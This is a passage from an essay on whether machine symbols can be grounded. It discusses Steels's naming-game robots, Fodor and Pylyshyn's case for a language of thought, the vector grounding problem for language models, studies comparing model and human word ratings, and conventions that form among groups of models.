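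| Overturning a name | Whether to switch | All of the above, plus the rival word and how many people pushed it |
| Accepting colour names | Which letter goes with which image | Five letters, the accept and reject buttons, the instructions |
| Joint-attention simulations | Categories and which word goes with each | The number of words, the acceptance rule, which observations count as the same object |

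Except for the planted rival name, the researchers in these cases did not choose which word went with which thing. They set rules for interaction, and the meanings emerged from the interaction, whereas the household robot's designer wrote the entry for "cup". But some of the researchers' settings did influence the meanings. When Steels's group put only blue samples on the table, the robots developed fine distinctions among blues. In both joint-attention simulations, the agents had exactly as many words as there were kinds of object, which gave them a strong hint about how finely to divide the world.

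### Did Steels solve the grounding problem?

Steels claimed that his experiments solved Harnad's problem of how a machine's symbols could have meaning of their own. He required that the meaning not come from people, a test Shakey had failed. As evidence, he cited the agents' rising success rate, since without coordinating they would have guessed right only by chance.

A modest version of the claim holds for colour words. The robots' word "wabado" reliably picks out certain samples without a person having to interpret it, and no person wrote a definition for the robots to copy. The robots would still fail Taddeo and Floridi's stricter condition, but so would almost any learner.

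Searle's objection is harder to answer with a success rate, because the man in his Chinese room also succeeds at everything without understanding anything. Searle thought that the power to mean something probably depends on the brain's specific biochemistry, as photosynthesis depends on that of plants. Steels replied that even photosynthesis can happen in different materials, and that how a system works can explain some things, whatever the system is made of. He gave the example of money, which doesn't get its value from the metal in coins and kept working when the euro replaced the franc, the lira and the mark. The reply weakens Searle's appeal to biology, but it doesn't show that success in a guessing game is enough for meaning.

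The standard that most weakens Steels's case is one he set himself earlier in the same chapter. He wrote that the problem is solved only if we understand, at least in principle, how individuals choose the meanings *they find worthwhile*, come to take a perspective, and combine meanings into larger representations. His group had made progress on the second point. In another experiment, robots developed words for spatial positions and ways of marking whose point of view they meant, as people do with "my left" and "your left". The colour game does little to explain the first point. The robots told colour samples apart because the script required it. They had no use of their own for any colour, whereas Monica drew the bus conductor large because buying a ticket was an event in her life.

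Steels showed how a group could start a grounded vocabulary from nothing, which is a large part of what Harnad asked for and more than Shakey had. He did not show how words come to matter to their users, and he did not address words like "serendipity" that no camera could ground.

A household robot has a different task from his robots. If it made up the word "wabado" for cups, nobody would use it. It has to join a community that already has its own words, as the newcomers did in his groups, and keep a score of how well each word works with each person. If it brought china to a girl who wanted her flask, it would lower the score linking her word to china and raise the score linking it to the flask, and next time it might pick up the flask.

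## Whether the premises rule out fixed symbols

The robot that keeps a score for each word and each person could be an ordinary symbolic program. Its designer could store "cup" as a LISP symbol, attach a table of people, vessels and scores to it, and write a rule that adjusts the scores after every request. This robot would only manipulate tokens, yet it would still learn to bring the flask. So the three premises can all be true without counting against every machine that uses symbols. Which machines they do count against depends on three properties that the phrase "fixed top-down symbol system" conflates.

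### Fixed, designed and symbolic

A system is *fixed* if using it doesn't change it. It is *designed* if a person wrote down its categories and what they mean. It is *symbolic* if it works by combining discrete tokens under rules that depend on the tokens' form, such as a rule that derives P from any expression of the form "P and Q". The household robot's original list has all three properties, but many systems have only one or two.

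The Gene Ontology is a designed symbol system, but it is not fixed. In computing, an ontology is a formal inventory of kinds of things and the relations between them. Biologists studying fruit flies, mice and yeast started this one in 1998 so that their databases would describe genes in the same terms. Its curators still write the entries, and they add, merge and retire terms as biological knowledge changes.

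A program can also learn symbolic definitions for itself. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) describes an experiment in which people learned invented words from examples. A "wudsy" might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. The programs that best matched people's answers learned rules from examples and started with a full set of logical terms, such as "and", "or", "not" and "all". Programs that only compared new objects with remembered ones did poorly. In the kitchen, a program that learns rules might start with building blocks that a person chose, form the rule "has a handle", and later change it to "has a handle or is the daughter's flask" without anyone writing the definition.

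Suppose an engineer trains a neural network on photographs of vessels until it names them well, then stops the training and installs the network in the robot. The network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, never change after that. The network is as fixed as the list, even though nobody defined a cup for it or gave it tokens to combine.

| System | Fixed? | Designed? | Symbolic? |
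|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's original list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Gene Ontology | No | Yes | Yes |
| A program that learns rules from examples | No | Only the building blocks | Yes |
| A neural network that has stopped learning | Yes | No | Nobody made it so |

The dynamic premise counts equally against the list and the frozen network, because neither will change when the family starts calling the flask a cup. It also counts against a designer who claims the authority to settle what "cup" means. The social premise counts against using one entry for everybody, but a symbolic program can easily keep a separate entry for the grandfather. The grounded premise counts against a system that has nothing but symbols, like the learner with only a Chinese dictionary, but Harnad's solution kept the symbols and connected the basic ones to the senses.

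So the premises count against a neural network that nobody updates, but not against a symbolic program that learns. Taniguchi and colleagues wrote in 2015 that designing a robot's intelligence from the top down would deprive the robot of adaptability. That often happens, because a person has to make every revision by hand, but a designer can also write a procedure that changes the entries.

### The argument for inner symbols

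The premises leave largely open whether thinking itself is symbolic, so that question needs its own evidence. The best-known argument that it is comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with artificial neural networks. They defended what they called Classical models, in which complex mental representations have parts, the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together, and mental processes respond to that structure.

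Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains the expression A. The connectionist machine has one node for "A and B" and another for A, and activity in the first causes activity in the second. The first node has no part that means A, even if someone labels it "A and B".

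Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that only the Classical kind of machine could explain why thought is *systematic*. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a huge phrase book could know how to say one and not the other, because any part of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. They argued that thought is like a speaker's English in this respect, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This would be a coincidence if each thought were a single node, but it is what one would expect if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.

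Their second argument concerns *compositionality*. Every brown cow is brown and is a cow, and the same pattern holds for red squares and many other phrases. They said we can explain this only by supposing that "brown" means roughly the same thing on its own as in "brown cow".

The three premises do little to weaken either argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that systematicity is a feature of grammar, not of vocabulary, which people learn piecemeal. When the family starts to use "cup" for the flask, "wash the cup" and "the cup is on the table" both change meaning, but the words still combine in the same way. So a language of thought could have a stable grammar and a vocabulary that changes every week.

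They also conceded that a Classical mind need not contain explicit rules and that a network of neurons could implement such a mind, two points that critics often raise against them. The fact that the brain consists of neurons therefore does not refute their view.

### What the experiments support

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues based their defence on experiments instead. They listed six marks of a language of thought:

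- it has discrete parts;
- a part stays the same whatever role it plays, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John";
- it applies predicates to things, as a sentence does;
- it has logical terms such as "not" and "or";
- its contents are available for many kinds of inference;
- it can represent abstract categories, such as a bottle of no particular shape.

They predicted that these features would tend to occur together, and looked for them in places far from spoken language. They accepted that minds also use images, maps and other formats.

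Much of their evidence comes from *object files*, the temporary records that the visual system keeps of the things in view. People can forget an object's colour but remember its orientation. They sometimes attach one object's feature to another, which suggests that the record has separable parts. If a picture of an apple appears on a moving shape, people are quicker to recognise the word "apple" on that same shape later, so the record includes the object's category as well as its appearance. Infants are relevant because they have no language yet. After seeing what two objects were for, four-month-olds looked longer when a screen came down and only one of the objects was there.

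Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, thinks that predictions from the language-of-thought hypothesis fit people badly. If thought had discrete parts that words expressed, it would be odd that children who can't read are unable to count the words in a spoken sentence. If people had a clean concept of the one who acts, they should easily learn to sort scenes by who acts and who is acted on, but about 40 per cent of adults in one study failed to discover this rule. Children under about five struggle to learn categories from even simple logical rules. The "wudsy" experiment tested only adults, as the researchers stressed.

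These failures are good evidence that people do not have logic ready for any task they are given. They are weaker evidence against object files, because the visual system might use structured records that people cannot consult when asked to find a rule. But the infant and visual evidence supports something much more limited than Fodor's single inner language. According to *Language and Thought* (2025), even Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not argue for one general language of thought, and instead suggest several smaller ones for different mental operations. *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), another reply to them, treats the idea as a sometimes useful abstraction over processes that do not fully match it.

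Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, separates the claim that some thoughts represent things in a language-like way from the claim that the brain processes them digitally, as a computer processes strings of digits. He argues that neuroscience rules out digital processing, but that some neural representations still mirror some of the structure of natural language. If he is right, Taniguchi and colleagues were correct to doubt that the brain contains strictly discrete tokens, but the continuous, distributed activity they propose instead is compatible with language-like thought.

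### Symbols that nobody designed

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that there seemed to be no explanation of systematic thought other than symbol processing. Neural networks have since become a serious rival explanation. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that networks now combine ideas and produce novelty about as well as people do when researchers hold both to the same standard. About 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. People are not perfectly systematic either, and both people and language models let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is valid. Griffiths and colleagues still saw a gap between networks and people, though a smaller one than ever before. They conclude that human abilities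 no longer show that the mind's own processes are symbolic, but they think symbols are still useful for describing the problems that minds have to solve.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) denies that networks have achieved human-like systematic compositionality. That is harder to defend now that models write working programs and formal proofs. The paper also recalls Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 point that if a network reasons systematically because it implements a symbol system internally, its success is no evidence that minds can do without one.

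Researchers can now look inside networks to see whether that happens. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied the open-weight language model Llama3-70B while it worked out abstract rules from examples. They found that early parts of the network turn words into abstract variables according to how the words relate to one another, middle parts find the pattern among the variables, and later parts turn the predicted variable back into a word.

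In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to see where such variables come from. Given "cup spoon cup, plate fork", the network should answer "plate", because the first and third items match (an ABA pattern). Given "cup spoon spoon, plate fork", the pattern is ABB and the answer is "fork". Li and Webb measured the average internal activity for role A and for role B, then replaced one with the other while the network was working. If the network used the role as a variable, its answer should switch to the one the opposite rule requires.

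With 200 training examples the answers almost never switched, and with 100,000 they always did. Networks trained on 100 different items also switched more often when they had learned more rules, 5 per cent of the time with two rules and 95 per cent with ten. The same signs appeared in simpler networks without the features that make modern language models seem suited to symbols.

These networks developed variables for A and B on their own, because varied data made memorising individual words a poor strategy. The variables are patterns of continuous activity, and the puzzles are very simple, so the result does not establish a complete language of thought. But it does show that the fourth row of the table above can change, since a network that has stopped learning can be fixed and symbolic even though nobody designed its symbols.

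### Doing without inner symbols

Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, want to abandon the view that minds and machines manipulate inner symbols. They start from process metaphysics, which takes change as basic and tries to explain stability. On their account, a word is a relatively stable pattern that guides people's much faster interactions. For example, saying "cup" at the breakfast table prepares everyone for someone to reach, pass or pour. They treat grammar as a set of skills for such interactions. They also hold that nobody has to connect a word to an object, because the word's form was never separate from its use.

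They think the grounding problem arises only for people who first split a word's form from its meaning and then try to join them. In their view, Peirce's triad makes that split, so they would drop the object and keep at most the sign and the interpretant.

Gregoromichelaki and Mills's position goes well beyond what the three premises could support, and it conflicts with them. The social premise compares a shared symbol system with an individual's *representation* system, and Taniguchi and colleagues built their account on Peirce's triad. Someone persuaded by Gregoromichelaki and Mills would have to rewrite the premises before using them.

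The inference that a process cannot contain symbols is also doubtful. An ordinary memory chip stores the robot's token for "cup" as electric charge, which leaks away, so the chip renews it about sixteen times a second. The token is therefore itself a process, but it is still discrete, and the program can copy it and combine it with others. Stable symbols may be patterns in a process, just as a whirlpool is a pattern in moving water.

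James Watt's steam engine governor is a better example of control without symbols. It has two metal balls on arms attached to a spinning spindle. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can behave intelligently without representing anything. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* defends the reply that the angle of the arms does stand for the engine's speed, because the valve uses it that way. But the angle varies smoothly and doesn't combine with anything, so it is a representation but not a symbol in Newell and Simon's sense.

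A governor needs no internal stand-in for the engine because the engine is always attached to it. A robot asked to fetch a cup from the next room has to act on something it can't currently see, and the paper argues that this takes an internal stand-in. That stand-in might be a continuous pattern or a token, and the example of Watt's engine doesn't help decide which.

### An approximation and its limits

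Taniguchi and colleagues were more generous to symbolic logic, which they compared with linear control theory, than to Newell and Simon. Most real machines are nonlinear, but engineers design good controllers by treating them as linear within some range.

For example, the force pulling a pendulum back depends on the sine of its angle. Engineers often replace the sine with the angle itself, which makes the equations easy to solve. The replacement is about half a per cent too large at 10 degrees and about 21 per cent too large at 60 degrees, so it works very well for the small swings of a clock pendulum but badly for a playground swing going high.

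The comparison with the pendulum is fair, and it weakens the charge that logic was simply mistaken to assume one unchanging symbol system. But an engineer can calculate the error for the pendulum in advance, while the robot's designer has no formula for how far a list will differ from what a family means and usually finds out when someone gets the wrong cup.

Cyc was the most determined attempt to extend the approximation to everything. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started it in 1984 to give machines common sense by having people write it down. By his death in 2023, it held tens of millions of statements. Its staff could not keep so many statements consistent in a single list, so they divided them into "microtheories" that each only had to be internally consistent. Vampires don't exist in one microtheory, but Dracula is a vampire in another about fiction. The staff of the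 largest hand-written system of its kind therefore gave up the assumption of one context for everything, though they still decided what the contexts were.

Cyc was useful in narrower settings. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to help medical researchers find groups of patients in its records. But Cyc never became the general foundation for machine common sense that Lenat wanted. That failure is only weak evidence for the three premises, because writing down common sense by hand would be slow and expensive even if no word ever changed its meaning.

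Lean, a formal language for mathematics, works so well because its symbols are fixed. People and AI systems write proofs in it, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. In 2026, AI systems use Lean to prove research-level results. Like the man in Searle's room, the kernel uses only the form of the expressions, which is all it needs to check a proof. Mathematicians can add definitions, and new versions of the main library revise some old ones, but using "prime" loosely doesn't change its meaning in Lean. An AI system can therefore try thousands of proofs and get a reliable verdict on each without asking a person.

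Even formal mathematics depends partly on human usage. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing 1 by 0 also gives 0, because it is convenient for every such operation to have an answer. A program could therefore prove a statement exactly as written without proving what the mathematician meant. Someone who knows how mathematicians talk has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended one.

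Fixed symbols therefore work where people are willing to adjust to the system. Mathematicians rewrite proofs that Lean's kernel rejects, and biologists learn the Gene Ontology's terms and ask its curators for changes. People also adjust to meanings that standards bodies set, such as the length of a metre. A kitchen robot should instead adjust to people, since no one wants to learn its definition before asking for a drink.

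### Which conclusions follow

The premises imply that a fixed, top-down system is a wrong account of *human symbols*, though technical terms controlled by an authority are partial exceptions.

To show that a fixed, hand-designed symbol system is not enough for a machine that talks with people, the argument must also assume that the machine has to match their usage. It needs some estimate of how much error people will tolerate and how fast their usage changes. Where the conclusion holds, the symbols cannot stay fixed, but a designer can still supply the first version and the machine can still be symbolic.

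The three premises do not show that Newell and Simon's hypothesis is false, since the score-keeping robot, with a camera to find cups, could satisfy all three and still be a physical symbol system. Piccinini's evidence about neurons, if it holds up, seriously challenges the idea that people think by manipulating discrete tokens, but it does not depend on how a community's words are grounded, change or vary.

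## Language models and the three premises

No designer specifies the meaning of "cup" in a large language model. The model is a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When it predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts its weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. In this way it learns that people fill cups, chip them and set them on saucers, and that football teams win them.

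Taniguchi and colleagues aimed their 2015 argument at hand-written lists, so as first stated it does not apply to language models. But the premises describe human symbols, and a machine can fail to match those however it learned. Suppose the family replaces the household robot's list with a language model. The robot can now discuss teacups at length, but it may still fail to recognize the steel flask on the draining board as the daughter's cup.

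### From symbols to vectors

A language model turns each token into a vector and does arithmetic on the vectors. Hamilton and colleagues also represented words as vectors, to measure changes in meaning. During training, the vector for "cup" ends up near the one for "mug". Unlike the robot's old token Cup, this vector reflects how people use the word. But Harnad's problem still seems to apply, because a vector's neighbours are only other vectors.

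The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière named this the *vector grounding problem*. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (draft 2023, journal version 2026), they ask how a model's vectors could be about things in the world without a person to interpret them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the worry with a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed in 2020. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers each castaway in the other's place. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when somebody asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they suppose that the castaways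 never notice the switch. Even then, most people feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing apart from what the castaways read into them.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for several relations, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "cup" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Cups |
| Sensorimotor | Inner representations of seeing or holding a cup |
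| Relational | Other words, such as "saucer" and "drink" |
| Communicative | A partner's use of the word, once the two have sorted out what they mean |
| Epistemic | Stored information, such as a database entry about cups |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. Linking "cup" to a stored image helps only if the image is already an image of a cup. They make an exception for logical words such as "and". They also reject Harnad's solution as merely sensorimotor, which is a little unfair, because the icons he described come from light reflected off real horses.

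### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their conditions for referential grounding from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. First, an internal state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. Second, a history of selection, through evolution or learning, must have given the state the *function* of carrying that information.

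The second condition makes error possible. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did. When an optical illusion triggers them, their response misrepresents the scene, because their function is to detect edges. If they had no function, we could say only that they sometimes respond to edges and sometimes to illusions.

A language model gets grounding indirectly through text, since the people who wrote about cups had seen and held them. Most of us also know about enriched uranium second-hand, and our word "uranium" still refers to uranium.

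The second condition is harder to meet, because a guess about the next word is right or wrong about a text, not about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière see two ways round this. One is the further training on people's preferences that companies usually give a model after the first round. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the one with fewer falsehoods. The training then strengthens whatever internal states helped to produce true answers, so those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. A model can still get things wrong after this training, just as the visual neurons can.

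The other route needs only next-word prediction, and Coelho Mollo and Millière defend it more cautiously. The same state of affairs can be described in countless ways, so a network may predict text more efficiently by tracking the state of affairs than by memorising the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being given the board or the rules. It still developed internal patterns that recorded whether each square was empty, held by the player to move or held by the opponent. When researchers altered the pattern for one square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. However, games have strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited parts of ordinary language.

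Judges can reward only what seems true to them. If they all share a mistake, training strengthens it, and one could say that the model's states have the function of tracking the judges' beliefs. This weakens the argument less than it might seem, because children also learn from parents with mistaken beliefs. Some training also rewards a model for results that don't depend on opinion, such as whether a program runs.

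The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod thought it odd that a final stage of training should determine whether a model's words have meaning, when earlier training gives the model most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and meaning are separate, since quite simple animals have meaningful internal states. They also accept a stranger consequence of their view. If an untrained network happened by luck to have exactly the same weights as a trained one, it would produce the same sentences, but they would mean nothing until the network had learned something.

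Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also sets a rather low bar for meaning. A reader of their post looking back on the paper objected that engineers also tune a feedback controller, such as the one that keeps an oven at a set temperature, until its internal states guide it to success. If selection for success is enough for meaning, the oven controller has meaningful states too. The two could accept this, because they claim only that some states in a model represent things, not that the model understands anything or has a mind. Their account therefore does not answer a sceptic who asks whether models understand in Searle's sense.

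### Which bat is in the window?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only because a speaker intends something by them. In one example, a woman named Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most people would still call her statement false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. In their view, a language model has no such intentions, and nothing else settles which bat its sentence is about.

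Philosophers on the other side rely on the causal accounts of reference that also cover Putnam's elms. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) summarises their arguments. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a model's input is more than a string of characters, because its words have a history of people using them to refer. Koch argues that a model can inherit the reference of names from its training data, as a person inherits the reference of "Napoleon" from other speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deferring to others does not remove the need for intentions. Sita could pass on a remark about a bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and her report would then mean whatever the speaker meant. But they think such cases are rare, and a model writing a new sentence has no particular earlier speaker to borrow from.

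The weaker half of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is their claim that nothing in the model can play the role of an intention. If a model is writing a story about a bat in a cave at dusk and goes on to mention wings, it has distinguished the animal from the sports equipment. Researchers could look for the internal state responsible and alter it, as they did with Othello-GPT, to see whether the story turns to cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could deny that such a state is an intention, but it would play the role for which they said an intention was necessary. They also set aside cases in which an output takes its interpretation from the user's prompt, and much of what an assistant writes is like this.

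Rhee, a physicist, takes a position in between. He thinks that reference usually consists of a pattern of abilities, which he calls a *referential profile*, and is rarely a single link between a word and a thing. Someone who refers to Paris, for example, can tell the French city from the one in Texas, answer questions about it, accept corrections and keep to the topic. People build these profiles from perception, memory and talk. Language models have only the traces that the profiles leave in text, which training turns into numerical relations, so any reference they have is derivative. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the kind that matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

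The disagreement matters little to a family that wants tea. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs. The family needs to know how much a machine can learn about cups from words alone, which experiments can test.

### What text leaves out

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500, which together used 18 scales. Seven scales did not ask about a particular sense or movement, but about qualities such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Six asked how strongly people experience the thing through a given sense, such as a flower through smell, and five asked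 how much they experience it through actions of a given part of the body, such as the torso. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, four times each.

The models' ratings followed human ratings well on most of the seven general scales, with correlations above 0.5 (1 means that the model and people ranked the words in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated). The models did clearly worse on the senses and generally worst on movement. Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual raters. In 16 of the 28 pairings of a model with a general scale, the model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. The same was true of 4 of the 24 pairings for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

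GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely related to vision in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to picture, and less on scales like taste. A scale's closeness to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains, but only 26 per cent of that in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Training on images probably helped, but the companies also made other changes between models, and Xu and colleagues had little access to the training details.

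Another study weakens the link between these ratings and contact with the world. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) began with GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Although it accepts images, its ratings matched people's poorly, with a correlation of -0.08 for vision. They then trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its score for how similarly it and people arrange words by sensory and bodily experience rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained further on only Dutch ratings reached 0.58 in English. That version also improved on movement, although its training ratings covered only the senses.

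Training on the ratings did not give the model a sense of smell or touch. Either it had already learned much of what it needed from text and the ratings taught it to apply this to a questionnaire, or it learned how people tend to fill in such questionnaires. In both cases, the score is poor evidence of whether a model's words are connected to the world. People can also know a word without matching the average human ratings. A person born blind would presumably rate the visual experience of a flower quite differently from the sighted majority and still know what a flower is.

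Newer models show a related pattern with abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". The models listed more associated words than people do, and fewer feelings and inner states. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and compared the mix for each word with the human mix. The best model reached a correlation of 0.38, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better. But when the same models rated nouns directly on emotion, social life and other dimensions, the best reached 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people.

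So the models have much of the information but do not use it as people do when answering freely. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the figure of 0.97 is for whole groups, and one person would probably match the group average much less well. The developers of all three named models have since released stronger ones. The mismatch did not shrink with model size, so the newer models may still have it.

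Robots that learn from images, joint positions and successful movements together are a better test of grounding than any questionnaire. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and the models of the company Physical Intelligence. They argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Connecting a language model to a robot adds nothing to the model's grounding if another program controls the movement. In these newer systems, however, training keeps some internal states because they helped the robot act successfully. A household robot of this type would have states for cups that training kept because they helped it grasp cups.

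### Words newer than the model

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, and its training text ends at some date, but people go on coining words. In 2024 Jonathan Zheng, Alan Ritter and Wei Xu collected recent English coinages and tested language models on sentences containing them and on nearly identical sentences that used an older word instead. A single new word almost halved the quality of machine translation. Models with later training text did better. Newer systems will have been trained on those particular words, but every model encounters words coined after its training text ends.

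Slang is an easier test, because a model has usually seen some of it. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compares how people and models judge several kinds of language, including sarcasm and the slang of people born around the turn of the century. In the second of its two studies, model and human judgements of sarcasm and slang had similar structures, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.75, but models still resembled people less than people resembled one another. GPT-4 came closest and Llama was furthest away, though both are older models.

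A familiar word with a new meaning can be harder for a model to handle than a new word, because its form doesn't show that the meaning has changed. A contest whose results appeared in 2023 collected tasks on which larger models do worse. One entry told the model to redefine π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4, because they had seen the usual meaning so often that the instruction had little effect. Models have since become much better at following instructions, but the daughter's "cup" creates the same conflict between a family's recent usage and a great deal of text about china cups.

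However, a language model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, because its answers also depend on the text it is given. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers told the model that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and the model wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing farduddles. A frozen network that sorts photographs of vessels cannot do anything like this. If the daughter tells the robot at breakfast that her flask is her cup, a good current language model can use "cup" her way for the rest of the conversation.

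To keep the new meaning after that, the system needs something besides the model. With retrieval, it looks things up before answering, which works for new words that somebody has explained online, but this family's words for its crockery aren't published anywhere. Memory suits the family better. The system saves a note, such as "the daughter calls her steel flask her cup", and adds it to the model's input the next time she asks. Using the system has then changed it, even though the model, its largest part, stays fixed. The saved notes closely resemble the designer's old list, but the system writes them from what people say and can delete them.

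Further training changes a model's weights, but what the model learns does not always carry over to other tasks. Wu and colleagues found that training on ratings transferred well between English and Dutch, but training on questions and answers hardly improved the model's ratings. A company that wanted its model to learn a new meaning for a word would have to check that the model could use it in conversation, not only in the format it was trained on. The change would also affect every customer at once, including those who don't use the word that way.

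Models may in turn affect how fast words change. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reported that academic speakers on YouTube used "delve", a word ChatGPT uses often, noticeably more after ChatGPT appeared. No one required speakers to use the word, but a company that adjusts a model's style now has a small influence on the vocabulary of millions of people.

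### One model for many households

A family may have a grandfather who calls his tea bowl a "cup", and a popular model has users in millions of such families. The model has also been trained on both British and Canadian English. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention, something "in the boot" may be in part of a car or in a piece of footwear. A Canadian ordinarily means the footwear. The model has to work out from the conversation which community it is talking to, and if the conversation gives no clue, it has to guess or ask.

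Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with individual raters about as well as they agreed with one another on all seven general scales, and better on several. This is probably because a model trained on many people's text lands near the average, and an average is usually closer to each member of a group than another member is. The model's guess is therefore likely to be a good guide to a stranger but a poor guide to how the grandfather differs from other people. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so consulting another person would add more variety than switching to another company's model.

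Models can nevertheless form shared symbols of their own. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 language models play much the same game as Centola and Baronchelli's human players. The models played for points instead of money, and chose letters or random strings instead of names for a face. Each model had a short record of its own recent games and was not told that it belonged to a group.

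The groups settled on a single name without central instruction, as people did when any player could meet any other. Some names won more often than chance would predict, even when the models showed no initial preference for them. A slight tendency in how the models reacted to wins and losses apparently grew as they played. Small groups of models that always used a rival name could overturn an established one, and the number needed depended on the model.

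This is good evidence that conventions can arise between machines. It also raises a worry about where those conventions will lead, because testing each model alone would not have revealed the group's bias. It is weaker evidence about human symbols, because the players in a group were copies of the same model and so were much more alike than any 24 people. The letters also stood for nothing, so the game tested whether the players agreed, but not whether their symbols referred to anything.

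People who repeatedly describe the same odd figures to each other settle on shorter descriptions, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found with tangrams. In 2024, Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi of Cornell University tested whether models that handle images do the same. Some of the models understood a partner's increasingly short phrases, but they did not shorten their own unless the researchers strongly instructed them to, and even that worked only for some models, such as GPT-4.

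Language models' failure to form such conventions seems to come from their training, not from a deeper limitation. In 2025 Hua, Artzi and a colleague trained models on examples of people forming these conventions, and the models became much better at it. Companies mostly train assistants to give full, clear answers to strangers, so the assistants spell out what old friends would leave unsaid.

### A model of everybody's world

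Taniguchi's hypothesis of collective predictive coding leads to a more ambitious account of what language models learn. He argues in *Beyond Individuals* that language already encodes a group's experience. If so, a machine that learns to predict language learns a *collective world model*, a picture of the world put together from many people's observations. He therefore thinks that predicting the next word is the most effective way to learn a language.

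This would explain why a system that has never seen a kitchen can give sound advice about one. It also fits evidence about vectors from different sources, collected in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026). If the vector for the word "cat" lies close to the one for "dog" and far from the one for "truck", the vectors for pictures of the three tend to have a similar arrangement. In one study, a simulated learner knew 21 pairs of a word and an image and had to match two new words with two new images, using only how similar each was to the pairs it knew. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and about 90 per cent of the time with 83 known pairs. Words could not predict the arrangement of pictures unless the way people use words had preserved something about how things look.

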